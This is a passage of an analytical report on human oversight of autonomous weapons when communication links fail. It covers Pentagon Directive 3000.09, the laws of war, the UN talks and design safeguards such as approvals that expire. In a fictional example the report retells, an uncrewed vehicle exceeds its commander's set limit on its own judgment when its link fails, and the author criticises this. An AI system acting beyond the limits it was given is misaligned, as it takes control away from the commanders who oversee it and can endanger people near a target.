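| It follows another truck | A miss, if someone checks which truck it hit | A person watching, or a closer comparison of the two trucks |
| It hits the marked truck, which has ceased to be a lawful target | A hit | New information about the people and the situation |

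Appearance was never enough to decide whether a target was lawful. Ukrainian drone commanders told Reuters that Russian forces carry fuel in water tankers, painted milk trucks and civilian cars, according to *Russian jammers target Musk's Starlink to blunt Ukraine drones*, a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify this independently. One commander said water tankers burned after a strike because they had petrol inside. The crews saw the fire only after the attack, and a picture of a closed tanker doesn't show what it holds.

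Recognition software can correctly label a vehicle "tanker" whether it carries petrol for an army or water for a village. Telling the two apart requires intelligence from other sources, which can go out of date even if the vehicle never changes. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such software compares pictures and steers but doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

Suppose that in 5% of attacks the marked target is no longer lawful at impact, and that the software is equally likely to hit it either way. In 1,000 attacks, a drone with a 20% hit rate would make 200 hits on average, 10 of them on unlawful targets. With an 80% hit rate, it would make 800 hits, 40 of them on unlawful targets. The share of hits on unlawful targets is 5% in both cases. An army that needed only 200 hits could get them with 250 attacks at the higher rate, but 10 would still be on unlawful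 targets.

The share depends largely on how long ago the decision was made. If people walk into the target area once every ten minutes on average, as in the earlier example of a lost link, the chance that someone has arrived is 3% after 18 s, 11% after 72 s and 89% after 22 minutes. A better tracker wouldn't lower these chances, though not every arrival would make an attack unlawful.

Supporters of onboard guidance can fairly reply that misses also kill people. The Molniya apparently missed its tank, and a drone that loses its link and has no onboard guidance may come down on a house. Steering accurately to a target that a pilot marked a few seconds earlier is often safer. The argument is much weaker for a lock from 2 km, and it doesn't apply to a target that no person chose.

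Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted by 24ur, points out that a human pilot can hesitate or change course at the last moment, even from far away. He doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. With current systems, a pilot who sees a soldier surrender can turn the drone away while the link works, but target-lock software is not programmed to detect surrender.

Researchers would need footage of the last seconds of each attack to find out how often the marked target was no longer lawful. If the link has failed, that footage never reaches the crew, and the explosion usually destroys any copy on board. Unless a second drone was filming, the army may know only that the weapon hit the object it was following.

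## Rules on human judgement and lost communications

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes between targets an operator selected and targets the software selected. If an American crew marks a truck for a drone with target lock and the link fails during the dive, the drone may finish the attack because an operator selected that truck. If the truck drives off and the software picks another one, no operator has selected the new target. The directive's wording on lost links changed between 2012 and 2023.

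### No rule that a human must be in the loop

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. It sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, which by definition can attack without further operator input. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who nevertheless claimed that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official may have meant only that a person always switches the weapon on, but in that sense a landmine also has a human in the loop, since someone lays it.

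The directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define the phrase. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is flexible and that judgement covers how, when, where and why people use a weapon. It said this doesn't require manual control. On that reading, a commander who sends a loitering munition to look for warships in an empty stretch of sea could exercise enough judgement without seeing the ship it hits.

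The phrase is flexible for a good reason. Requiring a person to approve each shot makes sense when the target is a truck in a village, but a ship under missile attack could be sunk while waiting for approval. However, the phrase sets no minimum time for a decision, no maximum age for the operator's picture and no requirement for a working link, so two reviewers could both read it correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

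The Department of Defense's rules on displays and controls are more concrete. The 2023 version requires them to show operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, and to give clear feedback on the system's status. A warning that the video has frozen would fit that requirement, although the text doesn't mention one.

### The sentence that disappeared

In 2012 the Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A tester could check this by cutting the link, putting a vehicle the operator had not selected in front of the camera and seeing whether the weapon attacked it.

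The rule was part of a list of weapons that could skip a review by senior officials, and another paragraph let those officials approve semi-autonomous weapons outside the list. The Pentagon could therefore have approved a drone that chose new targets after losing its link, but only if three senior officials agreed.

The 2023 version has no such sentence.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
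|---|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon loses its link | It must not engage targets that no operator had selected | No express rule, but the definition covers only weapons intended to engage operator-selected targets |
| A weapon can't finish the attack as intended | It must stop or ask an operator if it exceeds the intended time | The same, with the intended area and other limits added |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that skip senior review | Those that meet the lost-link rule | Those with no mode intended to be autonomous |
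| Supervised defence that skips senior review | Local defence of crewed bases and platforms, never with humans as targets | Equipment targets only, with networked defence and the defence of uncrewed platforms added |
| Waiver for urgent military need | It can't remove the legal review | The waiver clause makes no exception for the legal review |

The Pentagon kept part of the lost-link duty by moving it into the definitions. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon makes no exception for a broken link, so a drone designed to start its own search when contact fails has an autonomous mode and normally needs senior review. This is close to the 2012 position. The Pentagon's own article on the change, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), emphasises what stayed the same, such as the duty to use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law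 of war.

The 2023 wording requires designers to demonstrate less. The 2012 sentence specified how the weapon must behave if communications were degraded or lost, whereas the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its makers intend. If tracking software jumps to a neighbouring truck while the link is down, the jump is unintended, so the weapon remains semi-autonomous and the jump counts as a failure. The glossary lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the glossary explains this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". No design rule could prevent every malfunction, but under the older one testers at least knew which malfunction to look for.

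The clause on time and area is the 2023 version's best protection against a lost link. A weapon that can't complete its attack within the limits its commander intended must stop or get more input from an operator. If the link is down, it can't get that input, so it must stop. Its own clock and position are enough to determine when it has reached those limits.

How much this protects people depends on the limits. If people walk into the target area once every ten minutes on average, as in the earlier examples, the chance that someone has arrived by the end of the limit is about 10% for a limit of 60 s after approval and 95% for one of 30 minutes. The directive sets neither figure. It also has no express rule for cases where an operator selects a target and a bus then pulls up beside it, and the 2012 sentence didn't cover them either.

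### Stopping a supervised weapon in time

An operator-supervised weapon must let its operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the closest the directive comes to specifying the intervention window, but the wording gives no time in seconds and implies that some damage is acceptable.

Suppose a supervised gun mistakes friendly aircraft for enemy ones and fires at a new one every 5 s. The supervisor needs 8 s to understand what is happening, the round-trip delay is 2 s and the gun takes 1 s to respond. The stop command therefore takes effect after 11 s, by which time the gun has fired at three aircraft. A commander might accept losing three small drones, but nobody would accept losing three crewed aircraft, so whether the design is acceptable could depend on which friendly aircraft are nearby.

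The definition also says that operators must be able to intervene after a weapon failure, and the causes of failure include communications degradation. Taken literally, this means operators must be able to stop a weapon when its link is degraded, but they can't do so if the link has failed completely. A designer could meet the requirement by making the weapon stop by itself when the link fails, or could argue that the requirement covers only degraded links. The directive allows either reading, but under the second a weapon could continue its attack after losing its link, which would endanger people near the target.

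### Senior review and its exemptions

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

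These officials check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps the weapon within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check test results under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. Jamming is an obvious enemy action, so reviewers have good reason to ask what the weapon does without its link, but the checklist does not require them to. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly after it misbehaves, which may protect people from later weapons but not from one already in flight.

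The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause made an exception for the legal review. The 2023 clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, so a waiver probably still leaves that requirement in place.

Defences such as Phalanx and Patriot are the main reason for the exemptions. Supervised weapons can skip senior review if they defend crewed bases or platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks. They still need testing, legal review and ordinary approval. Their targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment. This restriction does not fully protect people, because equipment includes crewed aircraft such as the Tornado over Kuwait.

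The 2023 version extended the exemption in two ways that matter for remote control. A weapon that defends a base no longer has to be at the base, so its supervisor may depend on a network. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, without requiring the attack to be fast or massive.

The case for skipping senior officials' review of a weapon is much weaker for an uncrewed boat than for a crewed ship. A mistaken shot could kill the crew of a fishing boat to save a machine, and the supervisor relies on a communications link that an attacker has good reason to jam. An undefended uncrewed boat is easy to capture or sink, which is a reason to arm it but doesn't justify skipping the review.

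### What changed in 2026

The April targeting doctrine foresees AI initiating actions under human monitoring. But according to NDTV, it also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

The doctrine covers how the armed forces choose targets and doesn't replace the approval rules for weapons. "Human monitoring" only names a role, and the published account doesn't specify how much time the person must have to react or what the AI should do when that person loses contact.

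In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days, a deadline that fell on 3 September. The stated aims are to keep up with rapidly changing AI and to adopt systems that respect the chain of command. The paragraph ordering the update mentions neither lost communications nor the time a person needs.

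CSIS points out that the memorandum's annual reviews give the directive a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The reviews could help if each one takes account of new evidence on failed links, but they could also allow the Pentagon to loosen the policy a little every year.

There appears to have been no public report of an updated directive by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have approved an update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest known version, and it is unclear whether a successor will restore the lost-link sentence.

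The new command for these weapons has firmer dates. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that says the command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress passes no legislation for the command, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers "as necessary", according to the memo. The reported milestones don't include an update of the directive.

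Congress may write some of the policy into law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". A later administration would find it harder to drop the phrase once it was in a statute, but the bill doesn't define those levels, so the phrase would be no easier to apply. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the policy at the Pentagon and studies automation bias, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions to use force into law.

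The bill's reporting rules might do more. They would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests. If those reports recorded whether the communications link was working, they would begin to fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence.

Neither version of the directive covers software that only recommends targets and isn't part of a weapon. This exclusion matters because a target list can be out of date even when communications are working. Early in the Iran war, an American strike hit a girls' school that the military had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NDTV gives an estimate of 120 children killed. The published accounts do not establish that AI chose the school, but if AI had picked it from a database and recommended it to a human planner, Directive 3000.09 would probably not have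 applied.

CSIS wants to treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. A weapons review could then cover old target data. This definition might also be hard to limit, because almost every military map and database contributes to some attack.

### When the facts change after approval

The law of armed conflict applies whatever category a weapon belongs to. Three of its rules matter most here:

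- Distinction: attackers may direct force only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. They may not attack people who have surrendered.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do what is feasible to check the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

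Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack, even after approving it, if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would probably be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol. The Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, and its wording is that attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack.

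For the crew watching a truck, the rules could work like this:

| What changes after approval | Main rule | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| The tanker turns out to carry water for a village | Distinction | Cancel the attack |
| The soldiers climb out with their hands up | Distinction | Not attack them, even if the empty truck remains a lawful target |
| A school bus stops beside the truck | Proportionality | Cancel or suspend if the expected harm is now excessive |
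| The truck is about to reach an empty road | Precautions | Wait, if waiting is feasible |

The words "becomes apparent" make the duty depend on what people realise. The people watching before the Kabul strike missed the child on their video, and the inspector general found no violation of the law of war. Such a duty gives little protection when people are looking for something else, and even less when the link has failed and they can see nothing.

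When a link may be lost, the rules are better read as putting more weight on the decision before launch, because the precautions include the choice of weapon and method. A commander who knows that a drone will probably lose contact in its dive has to allow for people who may arrive afterwards, and should pick another weapon or moment if the risk is too great. One could instead conclude that a lost link ends the duty, since nobody can act on facts they don't have, but that would reward an army for buying weapons with poor links.

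The law doesn't ban artillery just because nobody can recall a shell, and defenders of onboard guidance can fairly compare a shell to a drone that loses its link 20 s before hitting a parked launcher. The comparison fails for a drone that searches an area for 100 minutes. A shell is in the air for a minute or two at most and goes where the gunners aimed it, but the searching drone's target, place and time of attack are all unknown when it leaves. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that this difficulty in predicting and limiting effects makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians.

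### What the Red Cross, campaigners and governments want

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The restrictions it proposed in 2021 include limits on how long the weapons operate, over what area and against which kinds of target. It also called for enough human supervision to allow timely intervention and deactivation. Limits on duration and area are especially useful because they still work when supervision fails.

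Human Rights Watch, a founder of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), it breaks that standard into parts such as time to deliberate, a weapon that passes relevant information to its operator, and a person's ability to intervene after activation. Delay takes away the first two. Meaningful human control is more demanding than the American standard of "appropriate levels", and a strict version would rule out many long flights without a communications link. It might also rule out defences against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to deliberate, unless the treaty made an exception.

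The United Kingdom's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The policy is realistic about missile defence, where live supervision may achieve little. It resembles the American approach in leaving the military to decide what the context requires, and it sets no general limit on how far in advance people may make a decision. British governments have argued that existing law is sufficient.

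The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal for binding rules at the review conference in November, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Opponents of a treaty generally argue that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons, that they have no agreed definition, and that more accurate weapons could spare civilians. Some American defence leaders also think the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

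Existing law does apply, and the treaty's supporters mostly accept this. The dispute is over whether general duties such as "feasible precautions" are specific enough for engineers to design to. For example, these duties do not specify how many seconds a drone may keep flying after losing contact.

| Rule or proposal | Time | Lost link |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | Attack must fit the intended time | Express rule against engaging new targets, for semi-autonomous weapons |
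| US directive, 2023 | Intended time and area, with no figures | Indirect, through definitions and the duty to stop or ask |
| US targeting doctrine, 2026 | Human monitoring, with no reported minimum time | No reported rule |
| Duty to cancel or suspend | Lasts as long as the attack can be stopped | Indirect, through precautions before launch |
| ICRC proposal | Limits on duration, and timely intervention | Limits that still work without supervision |
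| Human Rights Watch proposal | Time to deliberate | Ability to intervene after activation |
| UK policy, 2022 | Depends on context | Limits set beforehand can replace live supervision |

The 2012 sentence is the only entry that mentions the communications link, and it covers only one of the errors a link failure can cause. The ICRC's limits would cover more of these errors if a treaty or a commander set strict numerical values for the limits.

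### Two more years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to discuss what could form the basis of an instrument on autonomous weapons, as Travers (2026) set out beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*. A group of government experts had agreed on possible elements but left their legal status open.

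Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters halfway through the week, and Khaama Press reported around 100. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding text was still open. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding text by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not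 agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument a month earlier in a UN General Assembly committee.

The figures of 163 and 98 measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that 65 states changed their minds within a month. The ICRC describes the larger group as calling for "an instrument", which need not be binding, and the General Assembly has more members than the convention.

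In a 2023 report, the experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's operations. A protocol could turn these limits into duties that inspectors and courts can apply, and could specify what a weapon must do when it loses contact. A non-binding text could contain the same rules, and armies might adopt them sooner, but a government could ignore them without breaking the law.

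If the parties fail to agree in 2028, the supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only the states that join it. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither of the earlier treaties.

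## Designing oversight that works with delay and lost links

Engineers and commanders can decide, without waiting for a treaty, what a weapon does when its link is slow or broken. The table lists seven choices. Most weapons would need several, because each choice covers a different failure.

| Design choice | Failure it addresses | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | The link fails during the flight | Good information at launch, and no link afterwards | The scene changes on the way |
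| Limits on area, duration and target type | The weapon searches where nobody has checked for civilians | A clock, a reliable position and sensors that recognise targets | Position errors, false matches or limits that are too wide |
| Approval that expires | The weapon acts on an old decision | A clock and the time at which the camera took the picture | Someone was already close but hidden, or operators renew by reflex |
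| Abort after release | The scene changes while the weapon is in the air | A current picture, a command link and a weapon that can still turn | The order arrives late or not at all |
| Display of picture age | Operators take old video for live video | A time stamp from the camera | The stamp is wrong, or people ignore it |
| Fewer platforms per supervisor | Two attacks need attention at once | More trained people and control stations | Everyone watching shares the same mistaken belief |
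| Records for later review | Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Storage at both ends of the link | The explosion destroys the onboard copy |

### Decisions before launch

A commander who approves an attack before launch can consult lawyers and intelligence staff first, and jamming cannot undo the decision. This works well for a bridge or a fuel depot but badly for a truck, because the approval has to cover everything that might happen on the way. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as a person's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust its performance. Without a link after launch, the commander has only indirect control.

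That makes the weapon's test record part of the decision. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system. It recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a standard document that describes the tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses.

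A weapon can enforce a time limit with only a clock, but to enforce an area limit it must also know its position reliably. If navigation drifts by 1% of the distance flown, the weapon is 200 m off after 20 km, so a boundary 100 m from a village wouldn't protect the village. Limits on target type depend on recognition software and fail whenever it mislabels an object.

The number of civilian vehicles a munition may encounter depends on the area it searches multiplied by the duration of the search. If two civilian vehicles a minute enter each square kilometre, a munition searching 10 km² for 20 minutes may have to distinguish 400 of them from military trucks. Searching 1 km² for five minutes reduces that number to 10. If the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military truck, the chance of at least one false match falls from 33% to 1%. The smaller, shorter search is also much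 less likely to find a real target.

Limits on individual weapons don't limit the total harm a group of them can cause. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, warned in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that steps that each look permissible can add up to serious harm. Twenty munitions could each stay within its own limits and still attack the same crowded street one after another, so commanders also need a limit on the total number of attacks.

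### An approval that runs out

*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026), a paper on AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself), describes a failure it calls "execution under stale authority". The software checks its permission when it accepts a task, then acts on that permission even though conditions have changed. The paper's remedy is for the software to check again at the moment of action and refuse if the permission no longer holds. A simple way to apply this to a weapon is to give its permission an expiry time.

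Take a picture that clearly shows no bystanders in the danger area, where the explosion could injure people, or within 45 m of its edge. The nearest person whom the crew can't see could be standing just beyond that margin. At a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, that person would reach the danger area in

45 m ÷ 1.5 m/s = 30 s

The approval can therefore last 30 s at most. The clock has to start when the camera takes the picture, not when the operator presses the button, and it has to run until impact. If the picture and the command each take 1 s to arrive and the weapon flies for 15 s, the crew has 30 − 1 − 1 − 15 = 13 s to judge the scene.

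| Who might arrive | Longest approval with a 45 m margin | Margin needed for 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| A person walking at 1.5 m/s | 30 s | 45 m |
| A person running at 5 m/s | 9 s | 150 m |
| A vehicle at 15 m/s | 3 s | 450 m |

If a vehicle could arrive within 3 s, the 2 s delay leaves only 1 s for both the decision and the weapon's flight. No one can approve a strike from that picture unless troops have closed the road or the crew can see much more of it. In open desert with 3 km clear in every direction, the same rule allows far more time, because a vehicle would need 200 s to arrive.

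The rule does not protect a hidden person who is already inside the danger area, for example behind a wall or under a roof. It also tempts operators to keep pressing "renew". A renewal protects people only if it requires a new picture and enough time to look at it.

An approval can become invalid before it expires. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), also about AI agents, ties each approval to the context, inputs and software versions that the reviewer saw. For a drone with target lock, that would mean cancelling the approval as soon as the software starts following another truck, even if the approval had 20 s left.

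### Stopping a weapon after release

A missile released 15 km from its target at 300 m/s flies for 50 s, longer than the 30 s approval. The crew can still attack safely if they keep watching and can turn the missile away. In this example, the picture takes 1 s to reach the crew, the crew takes 10 s to notice a problem and decide, the command takes 1 s to reach the missile, and the missile takes 2 s to move its point of impact.

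| | Time that one clear picture must cover | Margin for a walker | Margin for a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abort possible | 1 + 10 + 1 + 50 = 62 s | 93 m | 930 m |
| Abort possible | 1 + 10 + 1 + 2 = 14 s | 21 m | 210 m |

With a working abort, the crew needs a clear margin only for the last 14 s, because they can still divert the missile if anyone comes close earlier. But a diving drone is most likely to lose its link in those last seconds, and if that happens, a crew that planned on aborting will have released the weapon with too small a margin. The crew should also choose an empty place for a diverted missile before releasing it.

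Designers can make a weapon continue only while it keeps receiving consent, rather than until it receives an order to stop. Such a weapon breaks off when the link fails, as the Blaze interceptor does, so an enemy can stop it by jamming the link.

In a June article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli favours inaction as the default for high-stakes attacks. The weapon would wait a set time before attacking and abort if no approval arrived. He would put this check outside the AI software, so that deceiving the AI wouldn't be enough to get permission to fire. This is sound advice against deception, but it can't help when the operator sees a clear picture and still approves the wrong target.

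### Showing how old the picture is

On the Predator that lost its downlink in 2016, the on-screen clock sometimes froze along with the picture. A counter in the control station could have kept running and shown the age of the newest camera frame in large figures, by subtracting the frame's time stamp from the current time. It could also have displayed a warning when that age passed a set limit.

This needs synchronized clocks on the platform and the ground, and a timestamp from the camera itself. If equipment timestamps the video when it reaches the control station, a picture that took 2 s to arrive appears new. Displays that generate predicted frames cause the same problem unless they show the age of the last real frame.

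Seconds are hard to judge during an attack, so the display could show the age of the picture as a distance. A circle around the danger area could grow by 1.5 m for every second of age to allow for people on foot, and a second circle could grow by 15 m to allow for vehicles. After 4 s, the circles would be 6 m and 60 m beyond the edge of the danger area, and the crew could see whether the last clear picture covered both circles.

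Target lists go out of date, like video. A list could show when someone last confirmed each entry, which might have prompted a question about the girls' school in Iran. But people can learn to ignore any figure that is always on the screen, so blocking approval when information passes an age limit is safer than only showing its age.

### How many attacks one person should watch

A limit based on fan-out would not account for how often the final stages of attacks overlap. If each munition spends one minute of every hour in the final stage, at random times, then when one of four munitions enters that stage, there is a 5% chance that at least one of the others is already in it. With ten munitions, the chance is 14%.

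Real attacks cluster much more than that, because a convoy offers several targets at once. A commander could limit each supervisor to one attack at a time and either make the other munitions wait or hand them to other supervisors. Waiting means losing targets and exposing the munitions to air defence for longer. Handing them over requires more staff, and the new supervisor needs a working link and time to understand the scene.

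Extra people help only if they judge independently, and the crews of the Patriot batteries that misidentified the F/A-18 did not. A second supervisor who hears the first one's conclusion before seeing the picture is likely to agree with it.

### Records that survive the attack

According to Small Wars Journal, weapons with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds. Investigators then struggle to tell whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible, and an army can more easily deny a violation.

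Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) describes Operation Spiderweb, which used roughly 100 drones, reportedly each with its own pilot, as a feat of coordination more than of machine autonomy. Ukraine says AI finished some of the attacks after the signal failed, but the paper's description could still be accurate. If each drone logged the last command it received, the logs would show how many attacks ended without a command.

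The control station should keep a timestamped record of what the crew saw and every command they sent. The platform should record its sensor data and the commands it received, and transmit this record during flight, because a loitering munition destroys its own memory on impact. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for records of AI agents, numbers the entries on each channel so that a missing entry can be detected as soon as the next one arrives. On a weapon's link, such gaps would also show when the supervisor had lost contact.

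Records can reveal when human supervision is only nominal. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes measuring how long reviewers take, how often they reject a proposal and whether they open the evidence. Its warning signs are approvals within seconds, evidence that nobody opens and a quarter without a rejection. A quick approval can be right when the target is obvious, so these signs justify a closer look but don't prove negligence. Records also come too late to protect the people in the current attack.

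### Shrinking permission at once and restoring it slowly

The choices so far don't settle what a weapon may do when a broken link is restored. Oktenli addressed this in another article for the Modern War Institute in August 2026. He writes that every autonomous weapon has a set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input. He wants that set to shrink at once when the evidence supporting it degrades, and to expand again only after deliberate checks.

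It is dangerous for a weapon to regain permission to attack as soon as one measurement crosses back over the threshold where permission was lost. An unstable link then makes the weapon switch back and forth between "attack" and "don't attack", which Oktenli calls permission flapping. Thermostats avoid the same problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one.

His proposal has four parts. Designers define the conditions for permitting each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking. They set a stricter rule for regaining a permission than for losing it. They tie the restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so that it lapses if the target track or the software changes. Testers then try to defeat the recovery rule.

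For a loitering munition whose link drops and comes back, the rule could require 30 s of steady contact and then a new approval, which takes the operator 10 s in this example. These figures are illustrative, because the article gives none, on the grounds that the rule should differ between missions.

| Time since the link dropped | Link | If recovery mirrors failure | Under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
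| 0 s | Down | Search and track only | Search and track only |
| 20 s | Back | May attack | Search and track, and the count starts |
| 23 s | Down | Search and track only | Search and track, and the count is void |
| 40 s | Back and steady | May attack | Search and track, and the count restarts |
| 70 s | Steady | May attack | The operator examines a new picture |
| 80 s | Steady | May attack | May attack if the operator approves |

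Under the mirrored rule, the munition could have attacked at 21 s using an approval given before the interruption. The stricter rule makes it wait until 80 s, and by then a truck moving at 15 m/s would have driven 1.2 km since the link dropped.

Requiring steady contact works well against flicker. If a disturbed sensor has a one-in-five chance of looking healthy on each check, it would pass ten checks in a row about once in ten million tries. That holds only if the checks are independent. A good decoy looks convincing in all ten, so having a person look again does more to protect bystanders than the waiting time does.

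#### What the caution costs

The stricter rule adds 40 s to the wait after the link becomes steady. At the higher loss rate in the earlier examples, 0.02 per minute, the chance of losing the platform during those 40 s is 1.3%. For a cheap munition, the lost targets matter far more than this risk.

If the link drops in 300 of 1,000 attacks, and the target is no longer lawful in 5% of those cases, the rule could prevent up to 15 mistaken attacks. If half of the 285 lawful targets leave before permission returns, the rule would also prevent about 143 lawful attacks, nearly ten for each mistaken one. An army could accept that loss more easily for parked trucks than for launchers about to fire at a city.

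An enemy who learns of the rule has a reason to jam continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that giving the weapon full permission on bad evidence only turns uncertainty into permission and doesn't defeat jamming. He would let the weapon keep a minimum set of abilities, such as tracking, moving, relaying data or returning. It could also keep attacking some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed. A defensive system facing a mass attack would have a different recovery rule from a munition near civilians.

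The reply answers the claim that a cautious weapon becomes useless, but the enemy still gains, because a truck that the munition can only watch has escaped attack for now. Brief interruptions that kept restarting the 30 s count would also delay an attack, so designers need to consider them when choosing its length.

Evidence for the approach comes from outside weapons. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) measured immediate restriction and cautious recovery in software agents. It also suggests a rule with two triggers, one for a sharp drop and one for a fall below a fixed level, but didn't evaluate it. A weapon would probably need both, since fog can degrade a picture too gradually to set off the first. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describes a research vehicle for similar experiments and uses simulation for validation.

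Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested an onboard monitor for parcel delivery vehicles in a laboratory and on a test field. The monitor watches how the vehicle performs and can pass control to a remote safety driver. This works when the vehicle has a good link, but a munition can't pass control to a person when the link itself is the problem.

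### The case for live control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defines meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in its actions. The operator doesn't have to steer the system, but needs enough awareness and time to decide. Hepworth and colleagues consider this standard too restrictive for war, but their definition is fair to those who support it.

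Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, more so than control during research and development. The best argument for this is that a person supervising live can react to something nobody foresaw. When a child walks up to the truck, for example, the supervisor sees the child and aborts.

Without a link, nobody can give that answer. A strict supporter would say the weapon must then break off, and would accept the missed targets. Bode and Watts also concede that training has limits and that people can't always exercise meaningful control in particular attacks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado formally had live control.

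### Command by prior instruction

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They draw on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task, such as a patrol, and leaves the method to subordinates. They argue that live control depends on a continuous link that an enemy can attack, slows autonomous systems down and doesn't match how armies assign responsibility.

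In their fictional example, which involves no weapon, an uncrewed ground vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message finally arrives.

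This is the best case for prior instructions, because waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier. But when the scene changed, the vehicle exceeded its limit to serve the commander's wider purpose. A munition that did the same might leave its approved area because the commander's purpose was to destroy a launcher. A commander can approve a detour while the vehicle is still driving, but approving a strike afterward changes nothing for the people it hit.

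The idea of command would be much safer for weapons if the platform could use its initiative to avoid harm, for instance by turning away or waiting, but never to widen its own permission to attack. Such a rule would fit the certified limits on behaviour that Hepworth and colleagues call for, although their example conflicts with it.

### Advance directives

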